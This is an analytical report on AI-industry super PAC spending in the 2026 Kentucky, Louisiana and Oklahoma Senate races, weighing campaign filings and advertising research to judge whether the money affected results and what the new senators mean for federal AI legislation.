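American Mission probably spent most of its Kentucky money on mail. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of campaign filings, recorded $363,000 for two mailings on 6 May. On 11 May it added $133,000 for text messages and other media, and gave a total of $676,000, which Citation Needed still showed in July. The listed items fall about $181,000 short of that total, which is the price of one more mailing, so American Mission seems to have paid for three. Those would have taken about 80% of its Kentucky money. An unofficial count of $362,000 from the spring matches the cost of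 two mailings.

The log is also some evidence that Leading the Future followed Trump in choosing Barr. The first entry for Barr came five days after Trump's endorsement and described him as "Trump-endorsed". From late April the group had to report new spending within 24 hours, so at least two of the three mailings probably went out after the endorsement.

American Mission's first reported spending for Letlow, $467,138, appeared in the filings by 17 June, ten days before the runoff. Transformer also recorded this amount. Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* lists two more payments, $111,136 on 18 June and $88,913 on 25 June. The three payments total $667,187, which is within $600 of a third of the $2 million pledged for Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, so the group may have planned to divide the money equally among the three states.

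Letlow received more help after the runoff, but it is unclear who paid for it. Tech Influence Watch put the combined total from American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group, at $1,523,384 after the election. Its *Louisiana* had shown $350,000 from Fellowship PAC in July. Subtracting that sum and American Mission's runoff spending leaves $506,197, which could have come from either group or both.

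American Mission filed an FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for Hern on 10 June, six days before the primary. It listed $101,980 for placing media and sending text messages, and $118,636 for producing and placing media. On 2 July the group spent another $252,901 on media and text messages for the general election, four months away, which brought the total to $473,517. Tech Influence Watch still showed the same total in October.

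The network came closer to meeting these pledges than to carrying out its plan to spend $140 million nationwide. In May American Mission promised to spend $1.5 million "immediately" in the states where Letlow, Hern and Montana's Kurt Alme were running. Its filings showed none of that money until June, but by early July it had reported spending about $1.43 million for the three candidates.

Leading the Future's spending was small for Senate races. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counted $2.37 billion of outside spending in 35 Senate races, an average of about $68 million each. In Kentucky, the main outside groups had spent at least $37 million on the primary, even though several of the available figures stop in March. A single FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that Fight for Kentucky, the group Elon Musk funded, bought $1.43 million of television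 advertising, more than twice American Mission's total for Barr.

Arizona Capitol Times (2026) listed Kentucky and Oklahoma among the places where AI-focused groups spent the most. Oklahoma fits that description better than Kentucky, where American Mission spent $676,368, only about 1% of the $55.5 million such groups had spent on federal races by August. The newspaper may also have counted money from the cryptocurrency industry, since its figures came from a tracker that covers both.

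The totals in the table exclude issue advertisements by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators and used such advertisements to support them. It could have done the same in the Senate races, so the totals are minimums.

### Both AI camps backed Hern

Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC in Public First Action's network, spent more to support Hern than American Mission or any other AI group. It spent $808,341, almost all of it on television, and reported the spending on 11 May, eleven days before Leading the Future endorsed him. Transformer labels Defending Our Values "pro-safety" and Leading the Future "pro-innovation", so people who disagreed about state AI laws were both paying for advertising for Hern.

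Both sides probably backed Hern because they wanted a good relationship with someone who was almost certain to become a senator. Each side could also have believed that Hern agreed with it, since support for a national framework leaves most of the details open. Leading the Future is very unlikely to have expected its smaller contribution to make Hern feel he owed his seat to one side of the AI debate.

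Two cryptocurrency groups also supported Hern. Tech Influence Watch's *Oklahoma* lists $735,613 from Defend American Jobs and $300,000 from Fellowship PAC, which made American Mission the third-largest spender among the four technology groups in the race.

Some of the cryptocurrency money came from the same donors as Leading the Future's money. Duong (2026) reported in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $74 million to the main cryptocurrency and AI groups. The firm helped to fund Fairshake, whose Republican arm was Barr's largest backer among the technology groups. Any gratitude Barr feels towards Andreessen Horowitz may therefore have as much to do with cryptocurrency policy as with AI.

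### What the advertisements said

The filings list the medium of American Mission's ads for the three candidates but not their wording, so it is unclear whether any of the ads mentioned AI. The network's advertising elsewhere suggests most did not. Duong found that the major AI groups focused on subjects other than AI. In Illinois, Think Big praised Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

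In New York, Think Big attacked Alex Bores over Palantir's work for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's backers. The group wanted to stop Bores because of AI regulation but evidently thought Democratic voters would care more about immigration enforcement. However, WYSU (2026) described an early advertisement against Bores that was about AI law.

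An industry group needs its candidate to win but doesn't need voters to agree with it about AI, so it can sensibly advertise on other subjects. Advertisements work best on subjects voters already care about. Semblen studied 1,300 online advertisements from the 2026 races and found that the economy and the cost of living came up most often, in 41% of those that argued a case. Fairshake took the same approach in 2024, when most of its advertisements had nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

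AI was also a risky subject, because an opponent could easily have turned an advertisement about it into an argument about layoffs or electricity bills. In a Fox News poll from May, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. But according to Axios, Leading the Future's own poll that month found that 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, with Republicans more optimistic still. The difference probably comes partly from the questions, since people can be hopeful about AI in general and still worry about their jobs.

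In the Kentucky primary, an advertisement about preemption would not have distinguished Barr from Cameron and Morris, because all three supported it. Mailings presenting Barr as Trump's choice would have helped him more, but there is no record of whether American Mission's mailings did this.

Advertising on other subjects also makes it harder for voters to see what a donor wants. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI groups in Texas used generic names that obscured their links to the industry. American Mission spent about $372,000 there showing one advertisement for Chris Gober, a House candidate. Viewers would have had to look up the group's filings to learn that AI investors paid for it. But a senator who wins this way has no public mandate to override state AI laws, which is a drawback for the industry.

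### What experiments have found about political advertising

Political scientists have found that advertising usually changes few votes in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, which compared randomly chosen voters contacted by a campaign with voters it left alone. The average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

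Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues tested television advertising in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). Working with the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, they randomly chose when and how heavily about $2 million of ads would run in different parts of the state. A week of very heavy advertising raised Perry's support by roughly 5 points, but most of the effect soon disappeared. Advertising just before a vote should therefore affect the result more than the same advertising months earlier.

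Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found much smaller effects in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020). They showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. Seeing an advertisement changed vote choice by an average of about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. They found little difference between primaries and general elections, but most people already had strong opinions of the presidential candidates, and voters know less about most Senate candidates.

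*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, examined elections from 2000 to 2018 by comparing neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. Advertising had much larger effects in races below the presidential level. These findings are not fully consistent with Kalla and Broockman's, partly because Kalla and Broockman mostly examined direct contact such as mail, phone calls and visits. Together, the two studies suggest that a Senate candidate can gain from a large advantage in television advertising, while a few mailings in a general election will probably do very little.

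American Mission supported Letlow in June under some of the best conditions for spending to have an effect, because the runoff had no party labels and the spending came in the last two weeks. Conditions were among the worst when it spent money supporting Hern in July.

### Could the money have decided the Kentucky primary?

The $750,000 pledged for Barr was about 1.6% of the $48 million that campaigns and their allied groups had spent in Kentucky by the end of March. The pledge also covered the general election, so this percentage overstates its weight in the primary. American Mission reported spending $676,368, equal to 1.4% of the $48 million. It spent this money after March, when several other groups were also spending heavily, so its share of the final total was probably closer to 1%.

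Barr beat Cameron by 139,241 votes, so the race was not close enough for a small share of the money to matter. For American Mission's money to have decided the primary, about 69,600 people, nearly 15% of everyone who voted, would have had to vote for Barr because of it and otherwise have chosen Cameron.

By a rough calculation, that was far out of reach. If printing and postage cost 60 cents apiece, one $181,000 mailing would have gone to about 300,000 addresses. Suppose all three mailings went to the same addresses, each address had one voter, and one in 50 of those voters switched from Cameron to Barr. Even on these generous assumptions, only 6,000 voters would have switched. The text messages and other media might have added some, but not tens of thousands.

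The timing also makes a decisive effect less likely. Barr already led by 19 points in a poll taken from 3 to 5 May, before the first American Mission mailing in the log.

### Could it have decided either vote in Louisiana?

The spending had a better chance of making a difference in Louisiana. American Mission spent $2.11 per voter in the runoff, compared with about $1.44 in the Kentucky primary and 58 cents in the Oklahoma primary. The June polls averaged out to a tie, and Letlow's own campaign had only $1.6 million going into the last weeks before the first round.

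Letlow won the runoff by 43,411 votes, so about 21,700 of her voters, or nearly 7% of everyone who voted, would have had to switch to Fleming to reverse the result. If American Mission's advertisements had persuaded 2% of voters to choose Letlow over Fleming, which would be a strong result for $667,000, that would be about 6,300 people. Letlow would still have won by almost 10 points without them. The money may have widened her margin, and it may have been reassuring when the polls looked bad, but the size of her win makes it unlikely that the money decided the race.

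The general election was far closer. The result would have been reversed if about 13,000 voters, or 0.9% of the 1.46 million who voted, had switched candidates. Money came in after June, but American Mission spent at most $506,197 of it and may have spent nothing.

Even if American Mission spent the whole sum, that was only 35 cents per voter. To decide the result, it would have had to win one vote for every $39. If every voter had seen an advertisement with the 0.7-point effect that Coppock and colleagues found, about 10,000 votes would have moved. But 35 cents would buy little more than a few online advertisements per voter, and any effect from the summer would have faded by November. Using Kalla and Broockman's average, the expected effect would be zero.

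The possibility is harder to dismiss than in Kentucky because so few votes were needed and Davis had little money to respond. Outside groups spent $1.75 million supporting Letlow in October. If most of the technology groups' money came then, it could have been part of a larger effort that saved her seat. But American Mission's spending might not have been essential, because Letlow's other allies would have had reason to spend more if it had stayed out.

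### Why the victories do not show an effect

All three candidates won, but they also had Trump's endorsement and were already ahead when Leading the Future announced its support. Comparing them with their defeated opponents therefore can't separate the effect of the group's advertising from the effects of Trump's endorsement, the candidates' existing popularity and other groups' spending.

Letlow credited Trump rather than the advertising. After the runoff she told WBRZ, in *Louisiana U.S. Senate race set as Letlow and Davis head to November* (2026), that Trump's was "the most powerful endorsement in the world" and that "I give him full credit for that". Candidates have an obvious reason to flatter the president, so her statement is weak evidence on its own. PBS News' *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* also mentioned her spending advantage and the support of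 prominent Republicans. Fleming lost despite being among the ten highest-spending Senate candidates in the country, according to News From The States.

Hern's race allows a slightly better test, because JMC Analytics polled it on 2 and 3 June, just before American Mission reported any spending for him. Hern had 41% and his four opponents had 15% combined, which gave him about 73% of decided voters. He then won with 69.8%, which shows no sign that the late advertising persuaded many undecided voters. But a single poll has a large margin of error, and Defending Our Values had already been advertising for Hern since May.

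High success rates elsewhere have the same weakness. On election night, White's *Election results* counted 88 seats where cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent in the primaries, and the groups had got what they wanted in 80 of them. Semblen found that the better-funded side won 90% of the called races between two nominees, but warned that this does not show the money decided them, since incumbents and favourites raise more. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives two examples from Texas, Gober and Jessica Steinmann. American Mission spent about $1.26 million on them, but both also had Trump's endorsement, and they won their primaries outright.

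A convincing test of whether the money made a difference would compare similar candidates who all had Trump's endorsement, with Leading the Future funding only some of them, preferably chosen at random. No political group has much reason to spend its money that way. The industry's efforts have no control group, although Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work on public policy at Facebook, described them as "a real experiment" in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

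### Access, gratitude and deterrence

The money could be worth spending even if it changed no votes. Leading the Future could gain easier access to the new senators, earn some gratitude from them, or make politicians who might otherwise oppose the group more cautious. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) described the spending as a bet that executives and companies could influence the AI bills in Congress.

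The best evidence is for an effect on access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman reported an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to campaigns. It told some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend if their office had been told. The experiment did not involve super PACs, but an office that makes time for ordinary donors would probably also make time for a group that had spent several hundred thousand dollars.

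Direct donations in Louisiana suggest that technology companies were also thinking about access. Tech Influence Watch lists $141,000 for Cassidy from Palantir, Oracle and Microsoft or their executives, but only $34,000 for Letlow from eight companies or their executives. Cassidy was the sitting senator for most of the campaign, and companies often give to incumbents to maintain a relationship. His defeat meant the industry would have to build a relationship with a new senator, and American Mission may have spent money in the runoff partly to start one.

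The evidence for gratitude is less direct. American Mission spent $252,901 supporting Hern on 2 July, when he had just taken almost 70% of the primary vote, the general election was four months away, and Democrats had not yet chosen their nominee. This spending is hard to explain as an attempt to win votes and makes more sense as a way to keep a promise to someone about to become a senator. Leading the Future may also have wanted another victory to show its donors.

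Senators who are grateful to Leading the Future won't necessarily vote the way it wants. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of donations and roll-call votes. In about three-quarters of the results, donations either had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Most of those studies covered limited donations made directly to candidates, before super PACs existed, so unlimited spending could have more influence. But in these races the senators also had other backers to thank. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than ten times as much as Leading the Future on Barr, Public First's network outspent it on Hern, and all three senators owed far more to Trump.

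Deterrence could be the most valuable of the three, because frightening many politicians costs less than defeating each of them. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, argued in Michigan Public's report that one junior member such as Bores would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Transformer interpreted the early donations as a signal that the AI lobby was "here to win".

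There is little sign of deterrence in the three Senate races, however. American Mission reported no spending against Cameron, Morris, Fleming or any of the Democrats, so a politician looking at these states would not have seen it punish any opponents, only reward its friends. The threat came mainly from the $8.2 million spent against Bores in New York. Its effect is hard to measure because the evidence would be bills that legislators decided not to introduce and speeches they decided not to give.

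The New York race also showed how the tactic can backfire. Micah Lasher, who won the primary without major spending by either AI camp, rejected both in his victory speech, telling them, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

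## How the results were judged and what the three senators mean for AI law

Leading the Future's candidates won nearly all of their primaries in 2026, but the group lost its largest general election bet, a Senate race in South Carolina. Barr, Letlow and Hern gave it three probable allies in a Senate that Democrats will control from January. They could help a compromise AI bill reach 60 votes, but Republicans will no longer decide which bills come to the floor.

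### The record across 2026

In the summer, Ted Lieu's office published a count of 25 wins and one loss for Leading the Future. It covered only the candidates the group supported in primaries, so it left out the campaign against Bores. The November tallies are harder to use because most of them combine Leading the Future's results with those of the cryptocurrency groups or its opponents in the AI industry. The table shows six of the most important of the 50 races in which Leading the Future spent money.

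| Contest | Leading the Future's spending | Nomination | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Andy Barr, Kentucky Senate | $676,368 | Won | Won |
| For Julia Letlow, Louisiana Senate | $667,187 to $1.17m | Won | Won by under 2 points |
| For Kevin Hern, Oklahoma Senate | $473,517 | Won | Won |
| For Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.1m to $4.8m | Won | Lost |
| For Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina House | $509,000 | Won | Lost |
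| Against Alex Bores, New York House | $8.2m | Bores lost | |

The group was active mainly before November. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cited a WIRED report that the group spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That is a little over a quarter of its $37.6 million total.

Buckhout's result could count as a win or a loss for Leading the Future, which paid for advertising in her Republican primary. She won the primary but lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against her in the general election. American Mission also spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint in Montana, whose House race was still too close to call the next morning.

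### The loss in South Carolina

Graham, a Republican, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election race. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put AI spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including his primary runoff. Late filings may explain the difference. By either figure, Leading the Future spent roughly twice as much on Graham as on Barr, Letlow and Hern combined.

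Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". The three winners largely escaped this kind of attack. On the same night, voters nationwide rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the industry's support may have hurt Graham. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Texas, Iowa, Michigan and Maine, so she might have lost even without the nickname or the industry's money.

Graham's loss in South Carolina is another reason not to read too much into Letlow's victory, since Leading the Future spent several times as much on him as on her. The group probably spent more on Graham because his race looked close, so the comparison does not show that its advertising was useless. But winning clearly did not depend on how much the group spent.

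### How counting changes the success rate

The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose methods Leading the Future copied, shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of races. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by competitiveness and counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

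The crypto and AI groups' success rate is also lower when measured in dollars instead of seats. In the primaries that White counted on election night, they got the result they wanted for 91% of the seats, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side, because they spent more per race on the contests they lost.

For Leading the Future the possible answers are even further apart:

| What is counted | Result |
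|---|---|
| Supported candidates in nominations decided by late June | 25 of 26 won |
| General elections for Barr, Letlow and Hern | 3 of 3 won |
| Competitive general elections it spent money on, by Transformer's count | 0 of 1 won |
| Share of all its spending that went to Graham and Buckhout | 12% to 14% |
| The same share, with the campaign against Bores added | About 35% |

The last row is debatable. Bores lost, as the group wanted, but Micah Lasher, who won the primary, also campaigned on AI safety. If the $8.2 million was meant to keep an author of a state AI safety law out of Congress, it worked, but there is little sign that it helped elect someone friendlier to the industry's policies, if that was the aim.

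It is also hard to decide which races were competitive. White lists Barr's primary among the competitive ones that the crypto groups won, which is fair for the contest as a whole, but Barr was the clear favourite by the time most of American Mission's money arrived. Conversely, many people expected Letlow to win her general election easily, so a count based on forecasts could treat it as safe even though she nearly lost.

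The morning after the election, White found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. This is weak evidence about Leading the Future's own results, because its money appears in White's account of only two of the twelve races, South Carolina and Buckhout's district. Most of the others involved crypto groups, Public First's network or Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

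### The verdicts after 3 November

Leading the Future bases its claim of success on the candidates it helped to nominate. It had been claiming early wins since April, and three senators with terms running to January 2033 are a better result than most of those. But according to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It had spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost, and $960,000 in a primary for Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost in November. In Colorado, it successfully opposed Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost, which suggests that their party affiliation hurt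 them more than the source of their money.

Other groups that favour regulation could claim victories on equally weak grounds. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported in October that Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both lost, but so did many Republicans whom the group had not targeted. Public First's claim is stronger about Congress than about advertising, because the change of majority made a law on the industry's terms less likely, regardless of what caused the change.

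Independent analysts agreed that the industry's super PACs had done badly but differed on how much AI had mattered to voters. Hashim (2026), in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

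These views conflict less than they seem to. Two days after his first analysis, Hashim and two colleagues wrote that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and worries about corruption (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). A voter angry about an electricity bill might blame a data centre, the utility or the president. In Kentucky, Louisiana and Oklahoma, where the campaigns were mostly about issues other than AI, Hashim's first judgement fits best.

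Hashim also expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. That loss of fear would hurt Leading the Future more than losing a single race, because it would make the campaign against Bores less effective as a warning. But the group still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to repeat that campaign twice. A politician facing a primary may care more about that money than about what happened in South Carolina.

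### The senators' first month and the seats they left

Hern took the oath on 30 November, as Hoberock (2026) had reported less than three weeks earlier in *Hern to take oath Nov. 30 to become Oklahoma’s next US senator*. He replaced another Republican, so the balance of the Senate did not change. Barr and Letlow were due to join him in January and stayed in the House until then, so the three had one vote in the Senate and two in the House for the last weeks of the old Congress.

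The three senators' committee assignments in the new Congress will matter more than the order in which they took office. The Commerce Committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, so a seat there would let one of them work directly on preemption rules. But Democrats will hold the chair and the majority on every committee, so Republican members will have to rely on amendments and negotiation.

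None of the three is known to have taken a position on a particular AI bill in the first month after the election. Barr's support in March for preemption is still the clearest guide to how any of them might vote.

Their moves to the Senate also cost Republicans at least one seat in the House:

| Seat | Result |
|---|---|
| Barr's, Kentucky | Democrat Zach Dembo won |
| Hern's, Oklahoma | Republican candidate Tedford won |
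| Letlow's, Louisiana | Runoff on 12 December |

Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, supported Dembo. Touchberry (2026), in *Democrat Zach Dembo flips key Kentucky House seat*, called the race an early test for Beshear, a possible presidential candidate in 2028. Dembo will succeed Barr in the House as part of the new majority, and Barr will be in the minority in the Senate.

The Louisiana runoff is between two state representatives, the Democrat Pat Moore and the Republican Gabe Firment. House candidates of all parties ran on one ballot on 3 November. LaRose and Thorington (2026), in *State Reps. Pat Moore, Gabe Firment advance to 5th District runoff*, explained that several Republicans from the Monroe area competed with one another, which let Moore and Firment take the top two places. Early voting opened on 28 November for the 12 December runoff, according to WBRZ's *Early voting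 begins in Louisiana ahead of Dec. 12 runoff elections* (2026), so the district had no winner in early December.

Blake Miguez left the Senate race in February to run for Letlow's House seat but ended up running in the 6th District instead. He also faces a runoff on 12 December, against the Democrat Chauna Banks. The political scientist Robert Hogan told Gallinaro that Miguez was heavily favoured but had won only about one in five votes despite a huge financial advantage.

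### What three votes can do in a Democratic Senate

The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. The table shows what 56 seats would mean if every senator voted.

| Task | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill once debate has ended | 51 | None |
| End a filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 | 11 |

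If Barr, Letlow and Hern all joined the Democrats, they would be one vote short of ending a filibuster, because the other 41 Republicans would be exactly enough to keep blocking the bill. The three could not block a bill by themselves, because Democrats could look for the four votes they needed among those 41. Their votes would be decisive mainly when a few other Republicans had already agreed to support a bill.

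Disagreement among Democrats would make Republican votes more valuable. Irwin and colleagues expected the party to fracture over AI because it had won with many different types of candidates and little consensus on what to do. A bill's sponsors would need one more Republican for every Democrat who opposed it. If three Democrats voted no, the sponsors would need seven Republicans instead of four.

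The election changed how the three senators could help Leading the Future. In a Republican Senate, the group's allies could have helped write a national framework and then looked for Democratic votes. Now that Democrats control the Senate, their leaders can keep such a bill off the floor. The group's best chance of preemption is now for Democrats to include it in a bill they want for other reasons, such as one on safety testing, in exchange for Republican votes.

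Barr would be a natural partner for that kind of deal because he has openly argued for one national system. But Democrats could also work with Republicans who agree with Josh Hawley, who opposed the moratorium on state laws in 2025. These Republicans could support federal safety rules that leave the states free to add their own. The more of them there are, the less Democrats need to concede to senators who want preemption.

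### The bills in play

By October both parties were preparing for this negotiation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill through in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. One possibility was a reported bill from John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though a deal on it seemed a long way off. Another was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

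Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act and Barr's bill on power for data centres would have to start again in January. Hashim expected Democrats to go further than the FRONTIER Act. He predicted that a bill with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027, and that it would override fewer state laws. He thought strict liability for developers and pauses on building data centres might even be possible.

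That timetable looks optimistic because it depends on Democrats agreeing among themselves, at least four Republicans joining them and Trump signing the result. Still, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Some Republicans were also open to stronger rules. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

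In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the midterms to make a federal standard and tougher oversight possible, but not to end the patchwork of state laws. Ending that patchwork was Leading the Future's main aim, so Congress could pass a federal AI law without passing the one the group wanted.

A future vote on such a bill may not show much about the influence of the group's money. Campaign Legal Center argues that election spending can determine whether a new officeholder supports a bill corporate backers oppose. But Barr supported preemption before American Mission reported any spending for him, so a vote for it would only match what he had already said. A vote by Letlow or Hern would be harder to interpret because their earlier positions are less clear.

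Trump's view is likely to matter more to all three. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, on Hashim's estimate of 261 House Democrats, 29 in the House. Hashim thought the scale of the defeat would encourage Republicans to go against Trump, and that Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Barr, Letlow and Hern owe their nominations largely to Trump, so they are more likely to support a strong AI bill after he has accepted it than to help pass it over his veto.
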